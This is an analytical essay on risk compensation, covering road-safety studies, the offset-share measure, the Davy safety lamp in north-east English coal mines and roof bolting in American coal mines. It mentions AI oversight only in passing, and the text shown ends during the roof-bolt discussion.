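# Safety inventions and riskier operation in mining, shipping and driving, and what they suggest about AI oversight

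## How a safety gain can be offset, and how to measure it

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a device or rule has made an activity safer. Engineers, psychologists and economists have studied it mainly on the roads, where drivers choose their own speed and the police count crashes, but there are also cases from mining, shipping and sport. The same issue now arises with AI, since a company that can watch an AI agent more closely may give it riskier work. Most of the debate is about how much of the safety gain the extra risk offsets, which is hard to measure.

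In the autumn of 1987, researchers in Finland put reflector posts, which show drivers at night where the road goes, along 548 km of two-lane rural highway. They had sorted the roads into 20 pairs and randomly picked one of each pair to get the posts, leaving the other 20 as a comparison. *Reflector posts* (Kallberg, 1993) reports that on narrow, curvy and hilly roads with a limit of 80 km/h, people drove faster in the dark, by 5 to 10 km/h where the increase was largest, and injury accidents in darkness rose by 40 to 60 percent. Drivers could see the road better and used that to go faster. On better roads with a limit of 100 km/h, the effects were small. The accident figures are less certain than they look, because three of the comparison roads had seen exceptionally many accidents before the experiment. With ordinary figures for those three, the estimated harm would have been about half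 as large, but the rise in speed doesn't depend on those roads.

James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, describes this as people "using up" the added safety through riskier actions. Economists call the same response offsetting behavior, usually when they want to estimate its size. When the safety gain comes from a government regulation, they call it the Peltzman effect, after the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American car safety standards had not reduced road deaths. The effect doesn't have to erase the whole gain, though people often take the name to mean that it always does. David Henderson, in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, compares it to the law of demand. People drive fast more when doing so becomes less risky, just as they buy more of a good when its price falls, but the law doesn't specify how much more. Peltzman agrees, and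 in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* he says that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute the size of the response in particular cases.

Some researchers dislike the usual vocabulary. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, prefers "human behavior feedback" because a word like "compensation" implies which way people respond and why. An OECD expert group chose the neutral word "adaptation" for a similar reason, according to Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*. The complaint seems fair, since a driver who speeds up on a better road may just want to get home and may never think about risk.

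People can offset a safety gain in two ways. They can take less care in the same job, by driving faster, standing closer or checking less often. They can also expand operations. For example, a mine owner with a safer lamp can open a gassy seam that nobody would have entered with a candle, and the miners in it may be as careful as ever. Reduced care can be measured in speeds and following distances, and expansion in tonnes mined and miles sailed. People who take less care usually bear a good part of the risk themselves, while those who decide to expand may work far from the danger.

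### Risk homeostasis

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made the much stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. He called this the target level of risk.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) sets out the steps of the theory, which works like a thermostat. A driver perceives some level of risk and compares it with a target, which depends on what the driver expects to gain and lose by taking chances. If the risk seems lower than the target, the driver speeds up or pays less attention; if it seems higher, the driver slows down. Together, these adjustments produce the year's accidents, and the survivors notice the toll, perhaps after some delay, and adjust again. According to the theory, better brakes or wider lanes therefore reduce accidents only until drivers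 adapt. Only a change in the target has a lasting effect, so Wilde put his hopes in measures that make people want to be safe, such as rewards for accident-free work.

Wilde gives the example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. If fear for their health was the only thing holding smokers back, they will smoke twice as many, and each smoker's risk will stay the same. Fewer people will quit and more will start, so smoking will kill more people in total. Wilde also claims, less plausibly, that people will cut back on other unhealthy habits until the overall death rate from their lifestyles is about the same as before.

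The best-known evidence is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, while drivers thought the roads had become dangerous, and then returned to their earlier trend. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, says the return took about a year. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel threatened, but much weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, since drivers with no such target would also relax once the new side of the road felt normal.

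The main objection is that the offset is usually incomplete. Evans compared the change in safety that engineers would expect with the change that followed in 24 cases. The results ranged from larger gains than expected to outright harm, and most were far from an exact return to the old level. He also pointed out that deaths per mile on one class of American rural road were more than nine times those on urban Interstates. Wilde's target is a rate per hour of driving, so differences in speed might explain some of that gap, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could close it.

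Wilde replies by counting deaths per head of population. The ILO Encyclopaedia entry acknowledges that accidents per kilometer fell greatly over the twentieth century, but says that accidents per head did not, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. Yet American road deaths per head fell by 26 percent between 1966 and 1987. Even a constant rate per head would not prove much, because people drove far more each decade, and that increase could cancel out an unrelated fall in deaths per kilometer.

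Wilde's theory does not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk, and it gives no way to measure it, a criticism that Vrolix takes from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. Wilde also allows a lasting gap between target and actual risk wherever people consistently misjudge the danger. Together, these make almost any accident figure consistent with the theory, since a lasting fall in deaths could mean either that the target fell or that people are misjudging the risk.

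Whether people take more risks when they feel safer is a separate question from whether those risks cancel the whole safety gain. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) tested the two separately during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Paris, experimenters with and without surgical masks asked more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions and noted how close each one came. Pedestrians came 1 to 4 cm closer to a masked stranger. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, the distance shrank by 12 to 18 percent. It shrank most for people who thought the mask cut their risk most, and there was no credible change for those who thought it made no difference. As Wilde would predict, people were responding to perceived risk. But when the researchers put their results into a model of contagion, the shorter distance fell well short of cancelling the protection,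 even though they assumed a poor mask that only halved the risk and a person who came 15 cm closer.

### The offset share

If the offset is a matter of degree, it needs a number. Start with the expected gain, which is the reduction in harm a device would bring if everyone went on behaving exactly as before. Then compare it with the reduction that people observe:

offset share = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ expected gain)

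Suppose an activity kills 100 people a year and engineers expect a new device to prevent 40 of those deaths. A year later, 80 people die, a reduction of only 20. The offset share is the fraction of the expected gain that was lost, which here is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. If 60 people had died, the share would be 0. At 100 deaths it is 1, as risk homeostasis predicts, and at 110 it is 1.25, meaning the device left people worse off. If only 50 people die, the share is −0.25, meaning people have become more careful. Evans thinks this may happen with seat belts, because buckling up reminds a driver that crashes occur. In his formula, the actual change equals (1 + *f*) times the expected change, so the offset share is −*f*.

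The same arithmetic works for a safety margin. In a 1976 experiment that Evans describes, drivers waited in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could set the car to accelerate normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, and they responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they gave up 74 percent of the extra margin. This figure is unusually clean because the experimenters controlled the car and tested the same people under both conditions, which is almost never possible with accident records.

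### Deaths per what?

The formula gives different answers depending on what one counts. Here is an invented mine, with a device that cuts deaths per tonne by 40 percent:

| | Output (million tonnes) | Deaths per million tonnes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| With the device, same output | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| With the device, output doubled | 20 | 6 | 120 |

Per tonne, the device delivered the full safety gain its makers promised, so the offset share is 0. In total deaths, the device was expected to prevent 40, but deaths rose by 20, so the offset share is 1.5. Mining has become safer per tonne but kills more people, and reporting only one of these results can make the device look like a complete success or a disaster.

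A third measure is deaths per miner, which can't be calculated from the table alone. If the owner doubled output by hiring twice as many miners, each miner's yearly risk of death fell by 40 percent, but if the same miners dug twice as much coal, it rose by 20 percent. A miner deciding whether to take the job would want this figure, while a government tracking mining deaths would want the total.

Comparing total casualties instead of casualties per user can greatly exaggerate a difference in risk. A five-year study that Evans reports compared 400 painted pedestrian crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 people in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones, nearly six times as many. But more people used the painted crosswalks, and after adjusting for this, they were still about twice as dangerous per pedestrian.

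A safety gain can still bring benefits even where the toll rises. The mine in the table produces ten million more tonnes of coal, which people wanted. Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, objected there that driving more "intensely" is itself a benefit, partly because it saves time. That seems right, but how far it applies depends on who bears the risk. A driver who risks only their own safety to get home sooner has chosen that trade, but a pedestrian killed by the driver never agreed to it. Economists would call this third-party harm an externality.

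### Other explanations for a disappointing result

Anyone who applies the formula to accident records attributes the whole shortfall to changed behavior. This is often wrong, because the device may work less well than it did in tests. If the device in the earlier example, which should have prevented 40 deaths out of 100, could really prevent only 20, there would be 80 deaths even if nobody changed their behavior. The true offset share would be 0, and the calculated share of 0.5 would come entirely from the engineers' overestimate of the device.

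People also misuse good equipment. Skydivers can wear an automatic activation device, which opens a parachute if the jumper hasn't. *Risk Homeostasis* (2020) covers eight years in which American skydivers adopted one such device. Deaths from opening a parachute too late or not at all fell, deaths under an open parachute rose, and the total stayed about the same, which the paper explains by Wilde's theory. But Parachutist's *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction* notes that some skydivers have died wearing devices that were turned off. Those deaths keep the total up even if nobody has become more daring. The steady total is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of jumps. American skydiving deaths later fell to a record low of nine in 2024, according to AVweb's *U.S. Skydiving Fatalities Reach Historic Low In 2024*, long after most jumpers had begun to use the devices. That is hard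 to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk, unless people were jumping much less.

The people who adopt a device first may also differ from those who don't. Holders of an American sports-car racing license crash more on public roads than comparable drivers do. Their skill may make them bold, but Evans points out that bold drivers may seek out racing licenses and would crash even more without the training. Random assignment, as with the Finnish reflector posts, rules out the second explanation, but few safety devices are introduced that way.

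Growth in exposure, the amount of the activity people do, causes the most trouble in the historical cases. Suppose the mine in the table would have doubled its output anyway because the price of coal had gone up. Then 120 miners died with the device when 200 would have died without it, so it saved 80 lives, and the offset share is 0 even when one counts deaths. The figures in the table are unchanged. To call the extra deaths an offset, one has to show that the device caused the expansion, which requires evidence of how much the owner would have dug without it.

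Finally, people may overrely on a device, trusting it beyond what it can do. Accident figures alone don't show whether people are doing this or deliberately taking more risk. Evans suspects overreliance at the painted crosswalks, where the paint seems to have given pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior didn't justify. Unlike a driver who knowingly uses better brakes to drive faster, a pedestrian who trusts the paint gains nothing from the extra danger, and would probably stop at the curb and look if told how little the paint does.

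## The Davy lamp and the working of gassy coal seams

The miners' safety lamp is a real case much like the invented mine in the last section. It made gassy coal seams safer to work, and mine owners then worked more of them. The lamp came into use in 1816 in the coalfield around Newcastle, in north-east England. Coal there gives off methane, which miners called firedamp. The gas usually has no color or smell, and air containing about 5 to 15 percent of it can explode when it meets a flame, according to Edwards's *The Miners' Safety Lamp*. The chemist Humphry Davy wrote in *On the Fire-Damp of Coal Mines* (1816) that most of it came from "blowers", cracks in the rock that could pour out gas for years, and that deeper mines generally had more of it. By then steam engines could drain deeper pits and hoist coal from them, but miners still mostly worked by candlelight.

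On 25 May 1812 firedamp exploded at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, in a deep seam that had been in production for about two years. The explosion set off the coal dust as well and killed 92 men and boys. John Buddle, the district's leading "viewer", or colliery manager, thought that fire caused only a quarter of the deaths in such disasters and that afterdamp, the poisonous gas an explosion leaves behind, caused the rest. In 1813 local people founded a society in Sunderland to prevent mining accidents, and two years later it asked Davy for help.

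### How wire gauze holds back a flame

*Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) describes the experiments that led to the lamp. Davy first found that firedamp needs more heat to ignite than other explosive gases such as hydrogen. He then watched flames travel down narrow tubes filled with coal gas and air. In a tube a quarter of an inch wide and a foot long, the flame took a second to reach the far end. In a tube one-seventh of an inch wide, he couldn't make the mixture explode. Flames also passed through glass tubes more easily than through metal ones of the same width, which Davy attributed to metal carrying heat away faster.

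A flame spreads because burning gas heats the gas next to it until that ignites too. A narrow metal passage takes so much heat out of the burning gas that the gas leaving it is too cool to light anything. Wire gauze works the same way because it is a sheet of very short, narrow metal passages. The coarsest gauze Davy tried, with 625 holes to the square inch, was fine enough to be safe in his tests.

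In the finished lamp, a cylinder of wire gauze surrounds the flame, letting in air and letting out light. If the air contains enough firedamp, the gas burns inside the cylinder, sometimes until the wire glows red, but the gas outside doesn't catch fire. The flame also grows as firedamp builds up, so a miner could use the lamp to detect gas.

Two other men had built safety lamps by then. William Clanny, a doctor in Sunderland, had described one in 1813. It used bellows to push air to the flame through water, and a boy had to carry the lamp and work the bellows. George Stephenson, an engineer at Killingworth colliery who later became famous for his railways, tested a lamp there in October 1815. It had a glass around the flame and let in air through a small tube, which he soon replaced with several smaller openings. He and Davy quarreled bitterly over which of them had been first.

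Davy's gauze lamp went underground at Hebburn colliery in January 1816. Soon afterwards, Buddle hung one in a gassy mine, saw it glow red-hot and told the people around him, "We have at last subdued this monster."

### What the lamp opened up

Before 1816, the main alternative to a candle in gassy places was the steel mill, a small steel wheel that a worker spun against a flint to throw off sparks. Buddle, in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), told the House of Lords that the work was so hard that two people had to take turns. The mill gave little light and could still explode certain mixtures of gas and air. A simple Davy lamp cost five or six shillings, and it replaced the mills completely.

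The lamp also let people stay where they would otherwise have had to leave. *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines*, by Davy, includes a letter from the Whitehaven collieries about two tunnels that men had previously lit with steel mills. Three months after the collieries got their first lamps, a great burst of gas came up through the floor while something was obstructing the ventilation. Nearly all the air in the tunnels became explosive, but the lamps kept burning without causing an explosion. The letter's writer was delighted to have had light in such a place "with the most perfect safety".

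Mine owners used the lamp in the same way on a larger scale. In *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain*, Galloway (1882) reports that Walker Colliery closed in 1811, reopened in 1818 with the help of the Davy lamp, and was still working more than sixty years later. Owners also went back into abandoned parts of Wallsend, Hebburn, Jarrow and several other collieries. In gassy mines, they had been leaving much of the coal underground as pillars to hold up the roof, and the lamp let them remove the pillars entirely.

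Buddle expected this from the start. In June 1816, after about three months of using the lamps daily, he wrote to Davy about the "national advantages" of an invention "calculated to prolong our supply of mineral coal".

This helps show whether the device caused the expansion, which was unclear in the invented mine. At Walker the lamp almost certainly did, since the owners had given up on working the pit by the light of candles and steel mills. The link is weaker for the coal trade as a whole, because steam engines, ironworks and gas lighting were also creating new demand for coal. Without the lamp, owners would still have dug more coal, though less of it from the gassiest seams.

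### Counting the deaths

The Lords asked Buddle whether the lamp had made explosions less common. He thought it had, but said that "the loss of life has been nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years. The lamp had been in use for slightly less than half of that time. He said this was because owners were now working far more dangerous mines, "which we could not have possibly worked without it". Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) differs from the transcript in reporting that Buddle said the loss of life had been greater since the lamp was introduced.

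A select committee of the House of Commons investigated mining accidents in 1835. According to Boyd, it counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20 percent. Much as Buddle had, it attributed the increase to larger output, more extensive workings and the opening of gassier seams. The committee also admitted that it had failed to get accurate figures, because the returns it had asked for were defective and many counties had sent none.

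James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, seems to find the opposite. In the north-east, miners' deaths per million tons of coal rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then kept falling gradually, apart from a jump in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95.

James counts deaths per ton, while Buddle and the committee counted total deaths, so the two accounts are compatible if output grew faster than deaths, which it probably did. Galloway puts British coal output at about 10 million tons in 1800 and 20 million in 1830. If output in the north-east grew at the same steady rate, each period with the lamp would have produced 40 to 50 percent more coal than the period before it.

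The table shows what this would mean for deaths per ton. It also includes John Sykes's 1835 counts from newspaper reports, which Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* reproduces.

| Who counted | Deaths before the lamp | Deaths after | Change in deaths | Estimated change in deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddle | not stated | not stated | about none | down by a third |
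| 1835 committee | 447 in 18 years | 538 in 18 years | up 20 percent | down 20 percent |
| Sykes | 323 in 1800–1814 | 587 in 1815–1829 | up 82 percent | up 30 percent |

None of these estimates shows a fall as steep as the one James describes, and Sykes's counts suggest a rise. The assumption about output may even make the lamp look more effective than it was. James notes that mining was expanding in other regions, so output in the north-east may have grown more slowly than in the country as a whole.

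Poor records, by contrast, make the years before the lamp look safer than they were, because many early deaths are missing. Boyd says that before 1814 colliery owners commonly buried accident victims without an inquest, and that inquests became frequent only after the Sunderland society complained to the magistrates. Some early figures are also hearsay. Holmes, in *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland*, quotes a geologist who had been told that 600 people died in the mines of the Tyne and Wear in two years, more than the committee could find in 18 years. Deaths per ton probably fell after 1815, but these counts are too unreliable to show by how much.

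Measured by deaths, the offset share is 1 on Buddle's unchanged toll and more than 1 on the committee's figures. Both results assume that without the lamp the toll would have stayed at its pre-1816 level, but it had been rising for decades. Sykes found 47 deaths in 1770–1784, 170 in 1785–1799 and 323 in 1800–1814. Some of the increase must come from better reporting, but owners were also digging deeper. If the toll would have kept rising like that without the lamp, the lamp might have saved many lives even though the total never fell.

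Even a perfect lamp could not have prevented most of the deaths. Buddle wrote in 1813 that ordinary accidents did more harm in the district than explosions. In 1815, for example, water from old workings broke into Heaton colliery and 75 people died. A modest rise in other accidents could therefore hide a large fall in deaths from explosions.

The people who decided to reopen a gassy pit seldom died in it. Owners did risk losing their investment, since sinking a single pit could cost more than £30,000 and Buddle told the Lords that nobody would insure a colliery against fire. But they didn't have to compensate the families of the dead if an inquest jury ruled the explosion an accident, as happened at Haswell.

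### Other reasons why miners kept dying

Some of the disappointment came from a serious weakness in the lamp itself, not from new mines. In an air current of six or seven feet per second, the flame blew against the gauze and could heat it enough to ignite the gas outside. Soon after inventing the lamp, Davy demonstrated this at one of the Earl of Durham's collieries, where Buddle held a lamp in a jet of firedamp from a hose. The gauze turned red-hot, and the explosion burned the nap off Buddle's coat. Davy told everyone present to put a shield around the lamp in such currents.

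The warning was not widely known. One witness, who said he had spent a great deal of time in mines, told the 1835 committee that he had never heard of the danger until Buddle described it there. The committee then had every known safety lamp tested at London University. Gas exploded in all of them except the one made by Upton and Roberts.

Five years later no northern mine was using the Upton and Roberts lamp, according to The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal Mines* (1843). The committee was a group of local men who spent three years studying mine safety after an explosion at the town's St Hilda pit in 1839. They found that the safest lamp went out if a miner dropped his hand suddenly, and in one pit even at walking pace. They feared that frustrated miners would take such risks to keep it burning that it would be more dangerous than the ordinary Davy.

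It is hard to say how many explosions the Davy lamp caused, partly because an explosion could easily kill everyone who knew how it had started. Buddle told the 1835 committee that his collieries had used 1,000 to 1,500 lamps a day for twenty years without a lamp causing an explosion. But he had the lamps looked after carefully and shielded in dangerous currents. The normal air current in his mines, at least in 1813, also moved at only three feet per second, about half the speed at which the lamp became unsafe. A mine with careless workers or faster air might have had a worse record.

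Damaged gauze was another danger. Edwards says that it rusted quickly in wet mines, and the South Shields committee listed a broken wire among the small faults that could cause a disaster. Neither says how many explosions damaged gauze caused.

Many miners didn't use the lamp. Galloway says that many mines kept using naked lights, either because the miners disliked the lamp's dim light or because people thought it pointless where they were blasting with gunpowder. At Haswell in 1844, the scientist Michael Faraday found himself sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a lit candle. In 1847 an explosion killed 73 people at Ardsley Main in Yorkshire, and the government's investigators blamed naked lights close to old workings full of firedamp. Deaths caused by naked lights are not evidence that the lamp led people to take more risks.

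The lamp's dim light may also have killed miners who did use it, since a miner who can't see the roof well may not notice that it is about to fall. Reporters from The Engineer went down several mines in 1866, when about 1,000 British miners were dying each year, and had "little doubt" that many of these deaths were indirectly due to the bad light, according to the magazine's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*. They had no figures to support this, but if they were right, the lamp prevented some explosions but increased other kinds of accidents.

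Neglected ventilation is probably the most important of these explanations. Enough airflow keeps firedamp from building up, and the South Shields committee concluded that mines had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" while neglecting ventilation. To save the cost of sinking more shafts, one colliery ventilated at least 70 miles of passages through a single pit less than 14 feet across.

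In 1835 Buddle was sending about 5,000 cubic feet of air a minute through Wallsend colliery, while the newer Hetton colliery had more than 96,000. That June an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 people. Galloway writes that as many as 840 people reportedly died in the pits Buddle managed, and has little doubt that poor ventilation was largely to blame. Buddle therefore had some reason to blame the seams rather than the ventilation.

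If managers provided less ventilation because they had lamps, that also offset the lamp's safety benefit, through reduced care instead of expansion. The South Shields committee suspected this, but couldn't tell whether the cause was an "erroneous conviction" about the lamp, which would be overreliance, or something "less defensible", which would be a deliberate saving at the miners' risk. The lamp may have given managers an excuse for bad ventilation, but it didn't create the problem. Buddle had already decided in 1813, before there was a practical lamp, that more powerful ventilation would do nothing to prevent explosions. He later changed his mind about at least one pit, which he told Parliament needed 18,000 cubic feet of air a minute, more than twice what he had once thought sufficient.

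### Better lamps and mechanical fans, 1850 to 1900

Mining became much safer in the second half of the nineteenth century, even as it expanded faster than ever. Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* collects official figures for five countries. Fatal accident rates fell by roughly 50 to 75 percent in all but Prussia, while Europe's coal output grew almost sevenfold.

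| | Years | Deaths per 10,000 workers, first year | Deaths per 10,000 workers, last year | Growth in output, 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1854–1903 | 41.7 | 12.0 | 4.6 times |
| France | 1853–1901 | 38.7 | 10.2 | 7.5 times |
| Belgium | 1851–1902 | 21.8 | 10.7 | 4 times |
| Austria | 1875–1903 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 17 times |
| Prussia | 1852–1903 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 21 times (all Germany) |

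These figures are deaths per worker, and total deaths fell much less. Output per British miner was almost exactly the same in 1903 as in 1854, so the workforce must have grown about as fast as output. That growth would nearly cancel the fall in the death rate, leaving about as many deaths each year as before. In France, 169 miners died in accidents in 1885, and about as many died each year around 1900, when there were two-thirds more miners. Buddle had also found an unchanged death toll, but in these later figures each miner was clearly much safer.

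Prussia's mining death rate rose by two-thirds between mid-century and 1870 and began to fall only in the mid-1880s. Murray and Silvestre suggest that rapid growth was itself dangerous. When Prussian mines increased production, they took on temporary miners who had less experience and were more likely to make fatal mistakes. On this account, a mine that expands because it has become safer can lose some of that safety even if the new seams are no more dangerous than the old ones.

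The first safety lamps worked best in still air, and the powerful fans that mines later installed blew them out. A miner whose lamp went out might have to walk up to three miles to a lamp room or risk relighting it where he was. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler designed a lamp that gave more light and could withstand a slight breeze, and Belgium made it compulsory in its mines in 1851. In France, Jean-Baptiste Marsaut later built one that stayed lit in both still and moving air. Edwards describes a Marsaut lamp from after 1882 with a metal bonnet around the gauze, a protection that most new lamps had by then.

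The fans were large, usually steam-driven machines that gradually replaced the furnaces mines had used to draw air through the workings. Théophile Guibal, who taught at a Belgian mining school, designed the most successful early model, and British mines had about 200 of his fans by 1876. In Germany's Ruhr district, the number of fans rose from 20 in 1871 to 316 in 1900. During the 1890s, deaths from explosions fell almost to zero in all five countries.

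Murray and Silvestre tested whether the fans had helped by running regressions on French figures for 1880–1899 and Prussian figures for 1867–1900, allowing for output, the price of coal and changes in the law. Years with more fans had fewer deaths from explosions. The number of fans made no clear difference to deaths from falling roofs and walls, as one would expect if the fans were responsible rather than a general improvement in the mines. Because owners might have bought fans in response to an accident, the researchers also used the previous year's number of fans. Higher output went with higher death rates. The evidence is thin, because there are only 54 yearly observations from two countries and the fan count for Prussia covers only the Ruhr.

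The regressions did not test lamps, because Murray and Silvestre could find comparable figures only for ventilation. Their case for lamps rests on mining journals, reports of trials and the timing of the fall in deaths, but safer explosives were coming into use at about the same time. In Britain, the timing suggests that better lamps were not the main cause of the early improvement. In 1868 about 60 percent of British safety lamps were Davys, 30 percent Stephensons and 10 percent Clannys, all versions of the early designs, yet by 1872 the overall death rate in British mines had fallen by more than half.

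## Roof bolts in American coal mines

American coal companies adopted the roof bolt more than a century after the Davy lamp. It did very well in trials, yet twenty years later their miners were about as likely as before to die in the roof falls it should have prevented. According to *The Road to Zero*, by the government mining engineer Christopher Mark (2024), falling roof killed more than 50,000 American coal miners in the twentieth century, accounting for half of all deaths underground.

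In the early 1900s miners held up the roof with wooden posts. Each man largely decided for himself how many to set, and a foreman in charge of about 80 men seldom spent more than five minutes a shift with any of them. An earlier paper by Mark, *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)*, describes how posts got in the way once mines began using machines. Machines loaded less than a tenth of underground coal in 1930 and nearly two-thirds in 1948. They needed clear space, and the rubber-tired shuttle cars that carried the coal away took up the full width of the tunnel. Mines began to support the roof with crossbars, and the gap between posts grew from 9 or 10 feet to 15 or 20. Machines also knocked posts over, which killed 14 miners in 1946.

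### How a bolt holds up rock

A roof bolt is a steel rod, usually 3 to 6 feet long, that miners insert into a hole drilled upward into the roof. In early designs, a metal anchor gripped the rock at the top of the hole, and miners tightened the bolt between this anchor and its head. If a strong layer of rock is within reach, the bolts suspend the weak rock from it. If not, they have to bind several weak layers together so that they act as a single beam, which is much harder. A bolt strengthens the rock so that it helps to hold itself up, whereas a post takes the weight of rock that has already failed.

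Bolts also leave the floor clear. The federal Bureau of Mines told companies that bolting could cut the time needed to load coal at a working place by 15 to 50 percent, allow wider rooms and speed up haulage. On safety, it pointed out that miners could install bolts within inches of the face, the wall of coal they were digging, and that machines could not knock the bolts down.

Posts did have the advantage of warning miners, because timber creaks and bends before the roof comes down. That is presumably why C. C. Conway, the Consolidation Coal engineer who began testing bolts in an Illinois mine in 1947, called posts "the miner's barometer". He meant to use bolts along with posts, and had "no intention to completely eliminate timbering".

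### The trials

The Bureau had no power to regulate mines, so it had to persuade operators to use roof bolts. Under its usual procedure, operators installed bolts alongside the normal timber, then removed the timber and watched the roof for several months.

Accidents were much rarer under bolts. Five mines in southern West Virginia produced more than two million tons of coal under bolts with no deaths and four lost-time accidents. Over a similar period with timber, they had two fatal accidents and 71 lost-time accidents. With bolts, the mines achieved this improvement while removing the pillars of coal that hold up the roof, which is especially dangerous work, and they also produced more coal per shift. Five Alabama mines produced about a fifth of their coal under bolts between 1948 and 1953. Roof falls killed 49 men there, only one of them under bolts, so the death rate per ton under bolts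 was about a tenth of the rate under timber. In 1954 the Bureau estimated that timbered sections nationwide were five and a half times as deadly as bolted ones.

Richard Maize, Pennsylvania's Secretary of Mines, was one of the few officials to resist. In 1949, after a man died, he ordered mines to stop relying on bolts alone, but the companies pressed him and he soon agreed to a permit system. By 1954 his department was reporting no serious or fatal roof falls along 885 miles of bolted tunnel.

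These comparisons probably overstate how well the bolts worked. Crews in the Bureau's trials learned the work under supervision, and many mines that started later had roofs where bolts couldn't grip perfectly. But the differences are too large for these factors alone to explain.

Bolts also kept dangerous mines open, as the safety lamp had done in gassy seams. Zeigler No. 3 had a notoriously weak roof and needed so much timber that it was about to shut down. Three months after it started bolting, output per shift had risen by 37 percent and accidents had fallen.

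### The national death rate

An equipment manufacturer wrote in 1956 that the coal industry had adopted roof bolting faster than any other change since mechanization began. By 1957 more than half of the soft coal mined underground came from under bolted roofs, and by 1961 more than 60 percent did, according to Coal Age's *Safety Gains Marred by Massive Fire and Explosion in 1968*.

If timbered sections were five and a half times as deadly as bolted ones, moving half of production under bolts should have cut the death rate from roof falls by about 40 percent. Instead, deaths per hour worked rose during the 1950s, reached their postwar peak in 1960, and by 1968 had fallen only to about their 1948 level. Over those twenty years, a coal miner's risk of dying on the job from any cause fell by 9 percent, compared with 36 percent for American industry as a whole and 49 percent for steel.

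Annual deaths fell from about 400 to about 100, but the number of miners fell by nearly the same proportion, so each remaining miner was no safer. Deaths per ton also fell, because digging coal with machines took far fewer men.

Based on the rate per hour, the offset share in 1960 was above 1, and in 1968 it was 1. But as with the lamp, changed behavior is only one possible explanation.

### Why miners were no safer

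Many miners died where there were no bolts. A 1951 Bureau study found that 74 percent of roof-fall deaths happened within 25 feet of the face, and three-quarters of those happened beyond the last permanent support. Better supports would not have protected these miners, who accounted for about 55 percent of all roof-fall deaths. Mark found much the same problem in the Bureau's accident reports for 1968. At mines with more than 15 employees, 58 percent of fatal roof falls involved blatant breaches of basic safety rules, and almost all of those victims were under no support.

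Miners had been walking under bare roof since long before bolts, so this dangerous practice wasn't a response to them. Mechanization had made it worse, because loading machines drew their operators' helpers into the unsupported area and the noise drowned out the sounds that rock makes before it falls. The Bureau's 1951 study found machine loading considerably more dangerous than hand loading, despite closer supervision. But bolts sped up the switch to machines, so they may have contributed indirectly to the rising death rate.

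The economic historian Mark Aldrich, in *Engineers Attack the “No. One Killer” in Coal Mining* (2016), emphasizes the growth of small mines. Only larger mines used bolts, and small companies employed a growing share of miners, which hid the benefit of bolting in the national figures. In 1968 small mines accounted for 10 percent of the hours worked underground but 31 percent of the deaths from roof falls, so their death rate from roof falls was about four times that of larger mines.

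Even so, Aldrich's explanation can account for only part of the stall. In 1968 the death rate at larger mines was about 24 percent below the national average. Even if there had been no small mines in 1948, the assumption most favorable to his explanation, the rate at larger mines would have fallen by only about 24 percent over twenty years, much less than expected from the trials. If there were already many small mines in 1948, it fell by less.

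Aldrich also thinks companies needed time to learn how to use bolts. This is plausible for the early 1950s, when supervisors and miners had to trust a method that looked, to one observer, like "holding oneself up by one's bootstraps". It could also explain why the death rate came down again after 1960. It is less convincing for 1968, when bolts had been in use for twenty years. Many of the men who died beyond the supports that year were experienced miners and supervisors, some of them at the country's largest coal companies. They surely knew that bare roof was dangerous.

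### Fewer and shorter bolts

Mark puts more weight on how sparingly mines used their bolts. His best evidence comes from Leon Kelly, a Bureau engineer who described three mines to the Illinois Mining Institute in 1950. In the first, 4-foot bolts passed through 2 feet of weak mudstone and anchored in limestone. The mudstone later thickened to 5 feet, but the mine kept using 4-foot bolts, which could no longer reach the limestone. The second mine began with 5-foot bolts, four to a row. These worked well, so it switched to 4-foot bolts, three to a row. About 6 percent of the newly bolted roof collapsed, which the operator considered acceptable. The third mine went from three bolts per row to two, because the roof usually stayed up long enough for the men to finish removing the coal.

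The second and third are clear cases of risk compensation. The operators saw that the bolts worked, and accepted more risk to save money. The first looks more like overreliance. Kelly said that people were afraid of the bolts at first and followed the pattern "religiously", but later assumed that the roof would stay up as long as there were bolts in it.

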